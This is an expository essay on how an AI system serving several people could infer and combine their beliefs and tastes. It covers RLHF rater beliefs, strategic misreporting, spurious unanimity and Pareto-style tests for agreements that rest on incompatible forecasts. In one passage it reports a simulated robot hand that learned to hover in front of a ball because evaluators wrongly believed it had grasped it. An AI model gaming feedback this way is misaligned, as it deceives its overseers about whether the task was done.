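*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a record of someone's behaviour doesn't determine their preferences on its own. The paper describes a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour, including the person's biases and mistakes. Even if we know exactly what someone would do in every situation, any reward function fits that behaviour when we pair it with a suitable planner. For example, Tom may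 pick early because he is cautious and chooses well, or because he loves risk and always chooses what he likes least.

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't help. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. If we reverse both the reward function and the planner, we get the same behaviour from a program of about the same length. Some absurd explanations are simpler still, such as one on which Tom values nothing and just happens to act as he does. The system therefore needs assumptions about people that it can't get from watching them.

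Savage's postulates are assumptions of this kind, and they exclude the man who always chooses what he likes least. But assuming rationality is not enough to separate beliefs from tastes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys work in economics and machine learning that assumes people maximise expected reward over time, apart from random influences that the observer can't see. With 10 situations and 3 actions in each, a complete record of how often someone takes each action in each situation supplies 20 independent numbers, but by Rawat and Rust's count, specifying the person's rewards, beliefs and patience takes 321.

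Economists often fill the gap by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This can't be true of both Nadia and Tom, because their forecasts differ, and assuming it would erase the disagreement that the system is meant to measure.

A more promising approach is to find situations where the tastes are already known. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis players that inferred servers' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. This was possible because servers presumably want to win the game and because the researchers restricted the form the beliefs could take. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work that likewise used tasks with known rewards to estimate people's beliefs about how their environment behaves. A cash bet on the weather might reveal Tom's beliefs, but only if money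 matters equally to him in both kinds of week. It may matter more after he loses a crop, because he has a bank loan to pay off, so state-dependent utility is a problem here too.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences and decision errors together for language models playing repeated games. Its method allows for lapses, a tendency to repeat earlier moves, and a failure to plan ahead, and it accounts for uncertainty about these flaws when estimating preferences. But the researchers supply the rules of the game and a model of how the partner will play, so they don't have to separate the players' preferences from unknown beliefs about either.

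Ratings also reflect both beliefs and tastes. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of an AI system's behaviour and developers train the system on their verdicts. In one example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. Someone who trusts the car's driving may prefer the cliff road, and someone who doesn't may prefer the longer one, even if both weigh time and safety the same way. In an experiment with human raters, changing what people believed about an agent's abilities significantly changed their ratings. A system that treated those ratings as pure expressions of taste would have wrongly inferred that the raters' values had changed.

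If a rater's beliefs are already known, the system can correct for them when interpreting the rater's feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses a simulated robot hand that learned to hover in front of a ball because evaluators watching a video thought it had grasped the ball. If their mistake were known, the system could count their approval in favour of grasping rather than hovering.

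Lang and Forré worked out when such corrections recover the rater's values completely. They assume that a rating is the sum of the values of the features the rater believes are present. The system can then recover the values if the beliefs it observes vary enough to cover every combination of features that can really occur. If a rater always believes that two features come together, the system can learn only their combined value from her ratings, which is a problem if one of them can in fact occur alone. The result is theoretical and takes a model of the rater's beliefs as given. Lang and Forré make a preliminary proposal to build an approximate one from large AI models.

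### Why principals might misreport

The system could also ask its principals for their forecasts and utilities, but they may have a reason to exaggerate once they know how it will use the answers.

Suppose the system averages the owners' reported utilities, and both accept the weather service's 60% chance of a dry week. If both report honestly, waiting scores 60 and picking scores 55, as before. Tom would rather pick. If he claims that an ordinary vintage is worth 90 to him instead of 70, the score for picking rises to 65 and the system picks. Nadia can switch the decision back to waiting by claiming that an ordinary vintage is worth only 10 to her.

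Principals can exaggerate their forecasts just as easily. With honest utilities and the original forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5, the average forecast is 0.55, and waiting and picking tie at 55. Nadia only has to overstate her forecast slightly to make the system wait.

In *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024) isolated the problem of beliefs by assuming that everyone has the same taste and attitude to risk. In their main example, two people share a sum of money that a planner must divide between two assets, each of which pays in a different one of two states. The planner averages the two people's reported probabilities. Because utility is assumed to be logarithmic, the best share to put in each asset equals the merged probability of the state in which it pays. Each person therefore wants the average to equal their own forecast.

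If Nadia and Tom are in this position, with forecasts of 0.9 and 0.2 for a dry week, honest reports would give a merged forecast of 0.55. But Nadia wants it to be 0.9, so she reports 1, and Tom wants it to be 0.2, so he reports 0. The merged forecast is then 0.5, and neither can do better by changing only their own report, which makes this a *Nash equilibrium*. Exaggeration can also make people look much further apart than they are. If their true forecasts were 0.7 and 0.6, they would report 1 and 0.2, and the merged forecast would be 0.6. In general, with two people and two states, the merged forecast in equilibrium is the median of three numbers: the two true forecasts and 0.5.

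With three states, exaggeration can leave everybody worse off. Chambers and colleagues take one person who gives the states probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and another who gives them 0, 1/2 and 1/2. In equilibrium, the merged belief gives each state a probability of 1/3. Both people would prefer the merged belief of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 that honest reports would have produced.

They also asked which rules for merging beliefs a planner could carry out despite such behaviour, if the principals know one another's beliefs and the planner doesn't. Any such rule must give the same answer when some of the principals move part of the way towards the merged belief. Averaging fails this test, because if Nadia moved from 0.9 to the average of 0.55, the new average would be 0.375. With an odd number of principals, at least three, a planner can instead use the belief with the smallest total distance from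 theirs, which is the median when there are two states. The reporting procedure that achieves this is more elaborate than asking for a forecast.

*Strategy-proofness* is a stricter standard, under which nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. A median rule meets it when there are two states. Chambers and colleagues leave open whether any attractive rule meets it when there are more than two.

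*Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts* (Bahel and Sprumont, 2020) studies rules that ask people for their beliefs and utilities, both of which may differ from person to person, and then choose an option. The rules must be strategy-proof and must choose an option whenever everyone ranks it first. In the main version of the model, any outcome is available in any state.

They illustrate it with a council that must choose a site for an airport and lets the choice depend on a race between two horses. Every rule that meets their conditions gives each state to one person, who gets her favourite site if that state occurs. With Ann and Bob as the only councillors, there are three ways to do this without handing both states to one of them:

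- Ann always gets her favourite site if horse 1 wins, and Bob gets his if horse 2 wins.
- Ann gets whichever state she thinks more likely, and Bob gets the other.
- Ann and Bob each start with a fixed state, and they swap if each thinks the other's state more likely.

With more states, a rule can combine such arrangements over different groups of states, but the outcome in any one state depends on at most two people.

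These rules do use people's beliefs, but they never choose a compromise site that is nobody's favourite, even when everyone would prefer it. Suppose Ann's favourite site is Bob's least favourite and vice versa, while both value a third site at 90% of their favourite. If they think the horses evenly matched, each expects about half of the best result from splitting the states, so both would rather have the third site for certain. Bahel and Sprumont show that a strategy-proof rule that never passes over an option everyone prefers must be dictatorial. They don't assume that the group has a coherent merged preference, so dictatorship arises for a different reason than in Mongin's theorem.

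The rules become more restrictive if the available sites depend on the state. Suppose site C is possible only in state 1 and site D only in state 2, while A and B are always possible. Ann likes D best and B second, and Bob likes B best. Ann chooses the site in whichever state she reports as more likely, and Bob chooses in the other. Ann thinks state 1 is more likely. If she reports this honestly, she chooses in state 1, and the airport goes to B in both states. If she claims that state 2 is more likely, she gets D in that state and still gets B in state 1.

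People may not see that answering honestly is their best strategy, even when it is. Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts*, required that the worst result of answering honestly be at least as good as the best result of answering dishonestly. In the main version of Bahel and Sprumont's model, only dictatorial rules meet this requirement.

All these results about the airport assume that the group can combine any available outcome in one state with any in another. Bahel and Sprumont note that insurance doesn't allow this, because a couple can't have the payout after a fire without paying the premium when there is no fire. Similarly, Nadia and Tom can't have a great vintage if the week is dry and an ordinary one if it is wet, because they must decide whether to pick or wait before they know the weather. The theorems therefore don't rule out a better procedure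 for them, though simply averaging their reports isn't one.

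## Testing whether an agreement rests on incompatible beliefs

Even if Nadia and Tom report their forecasts and utilities honestly, the system still has to decide how to treat their agreement on the winemaker's plan A. Nadia expects a dry week and likes the plan's gamble, while Tom expects rain and likes its safe vintage. Either of them would switch to plan B if they adopted the other's forecast.

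In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls this kind of agreement, in which people share a preference but not their reasons for it, *spurious unanimity*. He wrote the article for a 1997 conference and published it in print, almost unchanged, in 2016.

### Why a shared preference may not be enough

Mongin's argument has three premises:

- Anyone who ranks options on behalf of a group needs a reason for the ranking.
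- The bare fact that people prefer an option is not a reason to rank it higher.
- The reasons can come only from the members' preferences and their own reasons for them.

Mongin defended the claim about bare preferences with everyday cases. Someone may prefer reading to exercise, but that doesn't show that she should skip the exercise or that libraries deserve more money. A smoker can prefer to keep smoking even though stopping would be better for him. Tastes like these don't gain authority just because everyone shares them.

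Under the last premise, the group's agent may not bring in its own view of what is good. It has to work with the reasons its principals give it, and for plan A those reasons conflict. The agent has no permitted way to decide between them, so the agreement doesn't oblige it to choose plan A. It may still choose plan A on some other ground, and Mongin did not conclude that plan B is better.

Mongin's main example is a bridge between a poor country, L, and its fast-growing neighbour, T. Some people in L expect the bridge to bring a flood of goods, people and technology from T, and they hope this will sweep away a backward way of life. The others treasure that way of life. They think L is too small to interest T's businessmen, so they expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Everyone in L wants the bridge, and an international organisation is eager to build it as soon as they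 agree. Mongin thinks the organisation should not use this agreement to justify the bridge.

This argument doesn't assume that anyone is confused or irrational. Unlike the impossibility theorem, it also doesn't assume that the merged preference fits expected utility. Mongin therefore saw it as a separate argument against the Pareto principle, quicker than the theorem but less sharp.

Of the premises, an AI system is least likely to satisfy the ban on bringing in anything else. If it has already settled on weights for its principals, it can do more than Mongin's observer. With equal weights, for instance, it would choose plan B.

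### A duel, and how to construct more cases

Gilboa and colleagues, in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn. Either can back out. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. If a gentleman's probability of winning is *p*, his expected utility from fighting is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−5) = 6p − 5,

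which is positive only if *p* is above 5/6. Both want to fight, so each must be more than 83% sure that he will win. If they had the same beliefs, their expected utilities would add up to −4 whatever those beliefs were, and at least one of them would stay in bed. Gilboa and colleagues don't argue that anyone should stop the duel. They argue only that society can't use the agreement to justify it.

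People can also agree on a procedure because they hold incompatible beliefs. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), some voters want to approve an amendment and others want to reject it, and each camp believes that more than two-thirds of voters are on its side. Both camps therefore support deciding the matter by a two-thirds rule.

Mongin gave a recipe for producing such cases. Suppose Nadia thinks an event is more likely than not, and Tom thinks it is less likely than not. Suppose also that Nadia prefers outcome *c* to outcome *d*, while Tom prefers *d* to *c*. Let option *a* give *c* if the event happens and *d* if it doesn't, and let option *b* do the reverse. Each person's gain from choosing *a* over *b* is

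[P(event) − P(no event)] × [U(c) − U(d)].

Both brackets are positive for Nadia and negative for Tom, so the product is positive for each of them and they agree on *a*.

Mongin showed that in Savage's framework this works with any difference in beliefs, even if the probabilities don't fall on opposite sides of one half, because people can divide events as finely as they like. With the original forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5 for a dry week, the event could be a dry week together with a win on a wheel that everyone agrees wins 90% of the time. Nadia gives this event a probability of 0.54 and Tom gives it 0.45. If *c* is a 60% chance of a great vintage, with ruin otherwise, and *d* is an ordinary vintage, Nadia prefers option *a* by 50.8 to 49.2, and Tom prefers it by 65.5 to 64.5.

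There are infinitely many cases like this, though the narrow margins show that less is at stake when forecasts are close. Spurious agreements can also arise between people who share a set of probabilities, as two politicians do in an example from *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*.

### Looking for one belief that would support the agreement

A system needs a test to decide which agreements to set aside. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) begins with two trades that look formally identical. In one, Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice values an apple as much as two bananas and Bob values a banana as much as two apples, so Alice ends up with the apples and Bob with the bananas.

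In the other trade, Ann and Bill each have a dollar. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, while Bill puts the chance at 1/3. They agree that Ann gets both dollars if oil is above $100 then, and Bill gets both if it isn't. The standard economic model describes the two trades with the same equations, even though Ann and Bill can't both be right about the price of oil and Alice and Bob aren't wrong about anything.

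An agreement passes their *no-betting* test if it meets two conditions:

- Everyone affected prefers the new option to the old one, given their own beliefs.
- There is at least one belief such that, if everyone affected held it, they would all still prefer the new option.

Nobody has to hold the shared belief. It only has to exist.

The oil bet fails the test because no single probability of expensive oil would make both Ann and Bill want it. They care only about their expected winnings. If both gave expensive oil a probability of *p*, Ann would expect 2*p* dollars and Bill would expect 2(1 − *p*). Each starts with one dollar, so Ann would want the bet only if *p* were above one half, and Bill only if it were below.

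The following start-up deal passes the test. Agnes, a computer scientist, has an idea for a company that would make a $10 million profit if it succeeds and lose a $1 million investment if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry, who runs a venture capital fund, thinks the chance is only 30%. He invests the $1 million in return for half the profit, since a 30% chance of gaining $5 million outweighs a 70% chance of losing $1 million. He would accept the deal at any probability of success above 1/6, and Agnes, who risks no money, gains from it at any probability above zero. Both would therefore accept the deal if they shared any estimate above 1/6, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement.

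Pure bets always fail the test. Suppose each person's starting wealth is the same in every state and nobody likes risk for its own sake. Each person will then bet only if they expect to end up with more money. But under a shared belief, the bettors' expected gains can't add up to more than zero, so they can't all be positive. An agreement to share an existing risk can pass. When two equally cautious people have a fixed total of money to divide, a trade they both want passes if it brings each person's wealth in the two states closer together.

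Plan A fails the test because no single forecast would make both Nadia and Tom prefer it to plan B. Compared with plan B, Nadia gains 10 points in a dry week and loses 20 in a wet one, so she prefers plan A only if the chance of a dry week is above 2/3. Tom loses 20 points in a dry week and gains 10 in a wet one, so he prefers it only if that chance is below 1/3.

Gilboa and colleagues proved that a shared belief supporting an option exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the people involved, the option has the higher weighted utility in some state. The proof uses a game in which one player picks a state, an opponent picks a person, and the first player wins the amount that person gains from the option in that state. By a standard theorem about such games, some mixture of states (a shared belief) guarantees the first player a win on average exactly when, for every mixture of people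 (a weighting), the option has the higher weighted utility in some state.

Equal weights are enough to show that plan A fails, because plan B has higher merged utility in both states. The agreements that fail the no-betting test are therefore closely related to those that cause trouble for the Pareto principle. If an agreement fails the test, there are weights under which honouring it means choosing an option whose merged utility is no higher than the alternative's in any state.

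The test is easier to apply because nobody has to find out what the principals believe. Their willingness to go ahead shows that they meet the first condition, and the second depends only on their utilities. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a pension fund and an investment bank that want to make a large trade. The regulator sets the utility functions in advance, and the parties have to produce a single belief under which neither loses. An AI system could similarly ask its principals to name a forecast under which they would all still want the plan. Principals would then have no incentive to misreport their forecasts, though they could still exaggerate their utilities.

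The test depends on the assumption that utilities stay the same from state to state. Suppose Tom's gains and losses matter a fifth as much to him in a dry week as in a wet one. His choices would then fit a 56% forecast of a dry week just as well as they fit a 20% forecast with constant utilities. He would lose 4 points under Plan A in a dry week instead of 20, and both owners would want the plan if they shared a forecast of 70%. The same choices would therefore pass the test under one description of Tom and fail it under another.

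### Which hypothetical beliefs should count

The no-betting test allows any shared belief, however strange. Gilboa and colleagues illustrate the danger with Abigail and Bart, who each have two units of income and can invest them in a joint project. Abigail is certain that state 1 will occur, and Bart is certain that state 2 will.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abigail's return | 3 | 0 | 4 |
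| Bart's return | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The investment passes the test because both would want it if they thought the three states equally likely. Yet both are sure that state 3 won't happen, and without that state the investment is just a bet. Almost any bet could pass if someone added a state to the model in which the bet made everyone extremely well off.

*Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance* (Qu 2017) closes this loophole by requiring the shared belief to match every probability on which the parties already agree. Qu's example is a bet on the filling of a $90 pillow. Alice and Bob both think there is a 10% chance that it is goose down, in which case they resell the pillow for $150 and split the profit. Alice thinks the filling is probably polyester, and Bob thinks it is probably feather. If it is either, the loser pays the winner $10 and also pays for the pillow.

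Both expect to gain a dollar from this arrangement. They would both still want it if goose down had a 70% chance, so it passes the no-betting test. But if goose down keeps its agreed 10% chance, their expected results under any shared belief add up to a loss of $75. At least one of them therefore has an expected loss, so the bet fails Qu's test.

A stricter approach uses only the beliefs that people actually hold, or mixtures of them. Slides for *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2012) describe a simpler pillow bet between the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Robert Wilson. Each is 90% sure that he knows the filling. They bet $100 on it and must cut the pillow open to find out, which costs them $25 each. Each expects to come out $55 ahead, but together they are certain to lose $50.

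Brunnermeier and colleagues, in their 2014 article of the same title, call a situation *belief-neutral inefficient* if, under every mixture of the parties' beliefs, some alternative would be better for everyone. The alternative may differ from one mixture to another. A situation is *belief-neutral efficient* if there is no such alternative under any mixture. Many situations are neither. If plans A and B are the only options, plan B is belief-neutral efficient because no shared forecast would make both owners prefer plan A. Plan A is neither, because both owners would prefer plan B at a shared forecast of 50%, but Nadia would still prefer plan A at 90%.

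In *Pareto efficiency with different beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues propose a *unanimity* test, which requires each person to prefer the new option under every person's belief. Agnes and Barry pass because both would want the start-up deal at 90% and at 30%. If an agreement passes, everyone also prefers the new option under every mixture of the beliefs. When there are only two options, the agreements that pass this test are therefore the same ones accepted under the approach of Brunnermeier and colleagues.

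Restricting the beliefs in this way makes the result less sensitive to far-fetched states, but it also assumes that the truth lies somewhere between the parties' opinions. Gilboa and colleagues question this assumption because, once we know that at least one person is wrong, we can't rule out that they all are. In one of their examples, Amy gives three states probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and Bruce gives them 0.3, 0.325 and 0.375. Both want to make a swap that benefits Amy if state 1 is more likely than state 3 and benefits Bruce if state 2 is more likely than state 1. Probabilities of 0.325, 0.375 and 0.3 would support the swap for both of them. These probabilities are plausible, but no mixture of Amy's and Bruce's beliefs supports the swap for both, because none makes state 2 more likely than state 3.

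| Test | Extra condition | Must the system know the beliefs? | Plan A | Start-up | Amy and Bruce | Abigail and Bart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-betting | Some shared belief supports the option for everyone | No | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Qu's | The shared belief also matches the probabilities the parties agree on | Yes | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Unanimity | Each party's belief supports the option for everyone | Yes | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |

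The unanimity test can reject agreements that a reasonable merged policy would follow. Suppose the winemaker raises the chance of a great vintage in plan A's dry-week gamble from 50% to 65%. Nadia now prefers plan A at any forecast above 44%, and Tom prefers it at any forecast below 67%. A shared forecast of 50% would satisfy both, so the agreement passes the no-betting test, but it fails the unanimity test because Tom would reject the plan at Nadia's forecast of 90%. With equal weights and the average forecast of 55%, the system would still choose this version of plan A, by 60.5 to 57.25.

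### The case for honouring the agreement anyway

Mongin's argument concerns what people prefer, which he distinguished from what they decide. Voters can unanimously elect a president even though some would have preferred another candidate, and he accepted that such a decision has democratic authority although the Pareto principle doesn't apply to it. He thought spurious agreement probably creates a problem for that authority too, but not one serious enough to call it into question. The philosopher John Broome made a similar distinction. In *Weighing goods*, Broome (1991) called the Pareto principle "an ill-begotten hybrid" because it connects people's preferences with the general good. He thought preferences should bear on what ought to come about, as they do in a democracy, while the general good should depend on what is good for individuals.

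If Nadia and Tom each rank plan A above plan B on a questionnaire, an agent that takes their instructions has learned only what they prefer. If they compare forecasts, fail to persuade each other and then tell the agent to follow plan A, they have made a joint decision about their own vineyard. Mongin's argument does not entitle the agent to overrule them. Telling them that no shared forecast supports the plan would still be useful, since they may not have noticed.

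How much harm the agreement does also matters. The oil bet only moves a dollar from one willing adult to another, so a system that refused to arrange it would protect them from very little, but the pillow bet destroys a pillow. The case for stepping in is stronger still when the money belongs to someone else, and Gilboa and colleagues are particularly troubled by bets between retirement funds. But Qu worries that the stricter tests would block many more trades and depress economic activity.

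Overruling people can also damage the group itself. Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse discuss Howard Raiffa's advice in a chapter of Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark's *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008). Raiffa recommended that a decision maker with a panel of experts trace their disagreements back to particular probabilities and utilities, and adopt an agreement only if it doesn't come from disagreements that cancel out. He accepted that this could mean choosing an option that every expert thought worse than another. But he assumed that the decision maker didn't have to worry about the organisation's morale or survival, which an agent that depends on its principals' trust can't assume.

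*Regulation based on differences in beliefs* contains a more formal defence of leaving people alone. *Regulation based on differences in beliefs* sets out three conditions for a regulator:

- It doesn't object to a trade between people with identical beliefs.
- If it accepts several unrelated trades of this kind separately, it accepts them together.
- If it accepts two unrelated trades together, it accepts each of them separately.

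The only policy that meets all three conditions is never to intervene.

The no-betting test violates the last condition. Suppose Ann and Bill combine their oil bet with an unrelated exchange that benefits both of them. If they both gave expensive oil a 50% chance, they would expect to break even on the bet and gain from the exchange. The package therefore passes, although the bet alone fails. Principals could use this to get a bet approved. The natural response is to give up the last condition and test each part of a package separately, since people may accept a package only for its good parts. But someone then has to decide what counts as a separate part.

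There is little evidence on how people treat such agreements when they choose for others. In *Preference Aggregation in Social Choice Under Risk*, Ballyk (2025) had people make risky choices that affected themselves and one other person. Over a third were willing to accommodate the other person's attitude to risk, although they tended to favour attitudes close to their own. Attitudes to risk are tastes, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would honour an agreement that depends on conflicting forecasts.

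### Whether the problem is really about beliefs

Mongin thought that spurious unanimity could arise even when nobody is uncertain. In another version of the bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life in L and make poor people's lives more convenient. The cynics, as he calls them, want the traditional way of life to end but don't want the poor to benefit, because the poor may demand more political power once they are better off. The sentimentalists want to help the poor but would rather keep the traditional way of life. Each group thinks the bridge does more good than harm, so both support it. Mongin argued that the observer should not endorse the bridge based on their agreement, since the observer would first have to decide which of the two consequences is good.

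None of the tests above would catch this case, because there are no beliefs to compare. Gilboa and colleagues would not want them to, since they accept the Pareto principle under certainty and hold that tastes can't be wrong. The preferences of the cynics and the sentimentalists can also be merged without difficulty, because both groups give the bridge a higher utility than no bridge, so any positive weights favour it. If a system that works for people with different values followed Mongin here, it would have to ignore many ordinary compromises, and it has less reason to do so than in the case of plan A.

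But it isn't always clear where beliefs end and tastes begin. Mongin reports that Broome, as well as Hild, Jeffrey and Risse, object to accepting agreements about outcomes while rejecting agreements about uncertain options, because outcomes are themselves uncertain. A great vintage may sell well or badly, so Nadia's utility of 100 for it already includes her beliefs about the wine market. Mongin found this objection powerful.

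Hild, Jeffrey and Risse show how much can depend on how the outcomes are described. In their chapter in the volume edited by Fleurbaey and colleagues, Alice and Bob must decide together whether to order dessert. The menu gives no details. Dessert is worth 8 to Alice and 4 to Bob, and no dessert is worth 0 to each, so ordering dessert gives the higher total.

Alice and Bob both know that dessert will be either ice cream or pie. Alice values ice cream at −16 and pie at 16, and thinks there is a 1/4 chance of ice cream. Bob values ice cream at 16 and pie at −32, and thinks there is a 3/4 chance of ice cream. The expected utility of dessert is therefore 8 for Alice and 4 for Bob, as before. But if they average their probabilities and add their utilities, each dessert has a 50% chance, and ice cream is worth 0 to the pair and pie −16. The expected utility of dessert is then −8, so they should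 skip it.

The ice cream, in turn, will be either chocolate or vanilla.

| | Chocolate | Vanilla | Pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's probability | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| Alice's utility | 68 | −100 | 16 |
| Bob's probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Bob's utility | −136 | 320 | −32 |

Alice's expected utility is still 8 and Bob's is still 4, but the merged value of dessert is back up to 12. Splitting pie into apple pie and banana pie can bring it back down to −8. In *Flipping and ex post aggregation*, Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2003) argue that this *flipping* may continue as the analysis becomes more detailed.

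The result of the no-betting test also depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. With dessert as a single outcome, Alice and Bob both like it, and their agreement passes. With ice cream and pie as separate outcomes, Alice wants dessert only if the chance of ice cream is below 1/2 and Bob only if it is above 2/3, so the agreement fails. With chocolate ice cream, vanilla ice cream and pie as the outcomes, it passes again, because both would want dessert if they were sure there was no pie and thought chocolate twice as likely as vanilla. The agreement still fails the unanimity test with these three outcomes, because Bob would narrowly refuse dessert if he had Alice's probabilities.

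Broome avoids the problem by defining an outcome as a complete history of the world, which leaves nothing uncertain. He rejects the Pareto principle for uncertain prospects, and he notes that disagreement about probabilities doesn't count against a version that applies only to histories. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse agree that flipping would stop if people assigned utilities to fully described outcomes, but they point out that nobody can do this. A system that finds an agreement spurious should therefore check whether that finding changes when it describes the outcomes in more detail, starting with the details its principals care about most.

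## The restricted Pareto rule

The no-betting test and its rivals examine one agreement at a time. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa and colleagues instead limit the Pareto principle to *lotteries*, which are options where all the principals give each possible outcome the same probability.

Suppose Nadia and Tom still put the chance of a dry week at 0.9 and 0.2. Picking now is a lottery, because both are certain that it gives an ordinary vintage. A gamble on a roulette wheel is also a lottery if they both accept the wheel's odds. Waiting isn't one, because Nadia thinks it has a 90% chance of giving a great vintage and Tom thinks the chance is 20%.

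The *restricted Pareto rule* requires the merged preference to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every principal is. The rule doesn't cover the duel or the winemaker's plans, because the people involved disagree about the odds. So with equal weights and the average forecast of 0.55, the system can choose plan B over plan A, by 57.25 to 52.25, even though both owners prefer plan A.

Gilboa and colleagues assumed that the principals' preferences and the merged preference all satisfy Savage's postulates, along with a technical condition on probabilities. They proved that the restricted Pareto rule holds exactly when the merged belief p₀ and the merged utility function u₀ have the form

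p₀ = v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + … + vₙpₙ, where the v's add up to 1,

u₀ = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

These two formulas conflict under the full Pareto principle, as Mongin showed, but not under the restricted rule.

### The proof

The proof relies on events whose probability all the principals agree on. Such events exist because beliefs in Savage's framework are *nonatomic*, which means that events can be divided as finely as desired.

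Each event has a list of probabilities, one from each principal followed by the merged probability. Aleksei Lyapunov's theorem implies that any average of two such lists is also the list for some event. The impossible event's list is all zeros and the certain event's list is all ones, so all the principals must consider some events exactly 50% likely.

The merged belief must also give any such event a probability of one half. Suppose it gave event *E* more than that. Take two outcomes, *x* and *y*, where the system prefers *x* to *y*. One option gives *x* if *E* happens and *y* if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. Both options are lotteries with even odds, so every principal is indifferent between them. But the system prefers the first, which breaks the rule.

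Next, suppose every principal thinks that *E* is exactly as likely as some other event *F*. By Lyapunov's theorem, there is an event *H* whose list is the average of the list for *E* and the list for "not *F*". Each principal gives *H* a probability of

½p(E) + ½(1 − p(F)) = ½.

The merged belief must therefore give *H* a probability of one half as well, which is possible only if it gives *E* and *F* the same probability.

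So the merged probability of an event depends only on the probabilities that the principals give it. If each principal's probability for one event is the average of their probabilities for two others, the same is true of the merged probabilities. The merged probability of the impossible event is zero. As in the proof of Mongin's theorem, the merged probability must therefore be a weighted sum of the principals' probabilities. The weights add up to 1 because the certain event has probability 1 for every principal and in the merged beliefs.

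It follows that if all the principals give an event the same probability, the merged belief gives it that probability too. Lyapunov's theorem lets us divide the states into events with any agreed probabilities, so we can build a copy of any roulette lottery out of ordinary events. Everyone uses the same probabilities for these copies, so Harsanyi's theorem applies, and the merged utility function is a weighted sum of the principals' utility functions.

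The converse is easier to prove. If every principal is indifferent between two lotteries, each principal's utility function has the same expected value for both. The odds under the merged belief are the same as the principals' odds, so any weighted sum of the utilities also has the same expected value for both lotteries.

### Why agreed odds constrain disputed forecasts

The formula for utilities is expected, since the rule is Harsanyi's condition applied to lotteries. Gilboa and colleagues found it more surprising that the rule also restricts the merged belief, even about events whose probabilities the principals dispute. This happens because the principals can disagree about the probabilities of two parts of an event in ways that cancel out, so that they agree on the probability of the whole event.

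Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 90% chance that the week will be dry and a 10% chance that the price of wine will rise, while Tom puts these chances at 20% and 80%. Someone offers them a bet that uses a fair wheel. If the wheel lands on red, the bet wins if the week is dry. If it lands on black, the bet wins if the price rises. Nadia's probability of winning is half of 0.9 plus half of 0.1, or 0.5. Tom's is half of 0.2 plus half of 0.8, also 0.5. Both are therefore indifferent between betting on this event and betting against it.

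Suppose the system trusts Nadia about the weather, because she used to be a meteorologist, and Tom about prices, because he used to trade wine. It then gives the bet an 85% chance of winning and prefers to bet, which the restricted Pareto rule forbids. The weights in the formula must be the same for every event. If the system adopts Nadia's 90% for a dry week, it must also adopt her 10% for a price rise. If it uses the average for a dry week, 55%, it must also use the average for a price rise, 45%.

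This is a serious drawback for a system whose principals know about different things. The agreement about the bet is also suspicious, since Nadia expects to win because of the weather and Tom because of the price. Dietrich calls agreements that depend on conflicting beliefs in this way *indirectly spurious*. He avoids them by applying the Pareto principle only when the principals agree about the probability of every event.

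Pivato and Tchouante examine a smaller change, in which the rule covers an event only if the merged belief also gives it the agreed probability. The system in our example gives the bet an 85% chance, so the rule no longer applies to it. They state the rule for both preference and indifference, and prove that it still makes the merged utility function a weighted sum with no negative weights. But the rule no longer restricts the merged belief.

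### When there are few states

The proof doesn't work if the principals distinguish only a few states. If the only states are a dry week and a wet week, Nadia and Tom agree only on the probabilities of the certain event and the impossible one, so the only lotteries are options that give the same outcome whether the week is dry or wet. Neither owner is indifferent between any two of the three vintages, so the rule requires nothing, and a system could satisfy it while preferring a ruined crop to a great vintage.

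Extending the rule to shared preferences would help only a little. The system would have to rank the three vintages in the usual order, but it could still place an ordinary vintage anywhere between the other two and use any forecast.

A roulette wheel solves the problem if the owners and the system all accept its odds. Harsanyi's theorem then applies to gambles on the wheel, and bets that combine the wheel with the weather, like the one above, restore the formula for beliefs.

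Without a wheel, it may be hard to find events whose probability everyone agrees on. Pivato and Tchouante point out that we can recognise such events only if we know the principals' beliefs precisely. They suggest using events to which even people with very different beliefs assign nearly the same probability. For example, Nadia and Tom may disagree about how warm the week will be, but if their beliefs are reasonably smooth, both will give about a 10% chance that the sixth decimal place of the average temperature is a 7. Their probabilities get closer for later decimal places.

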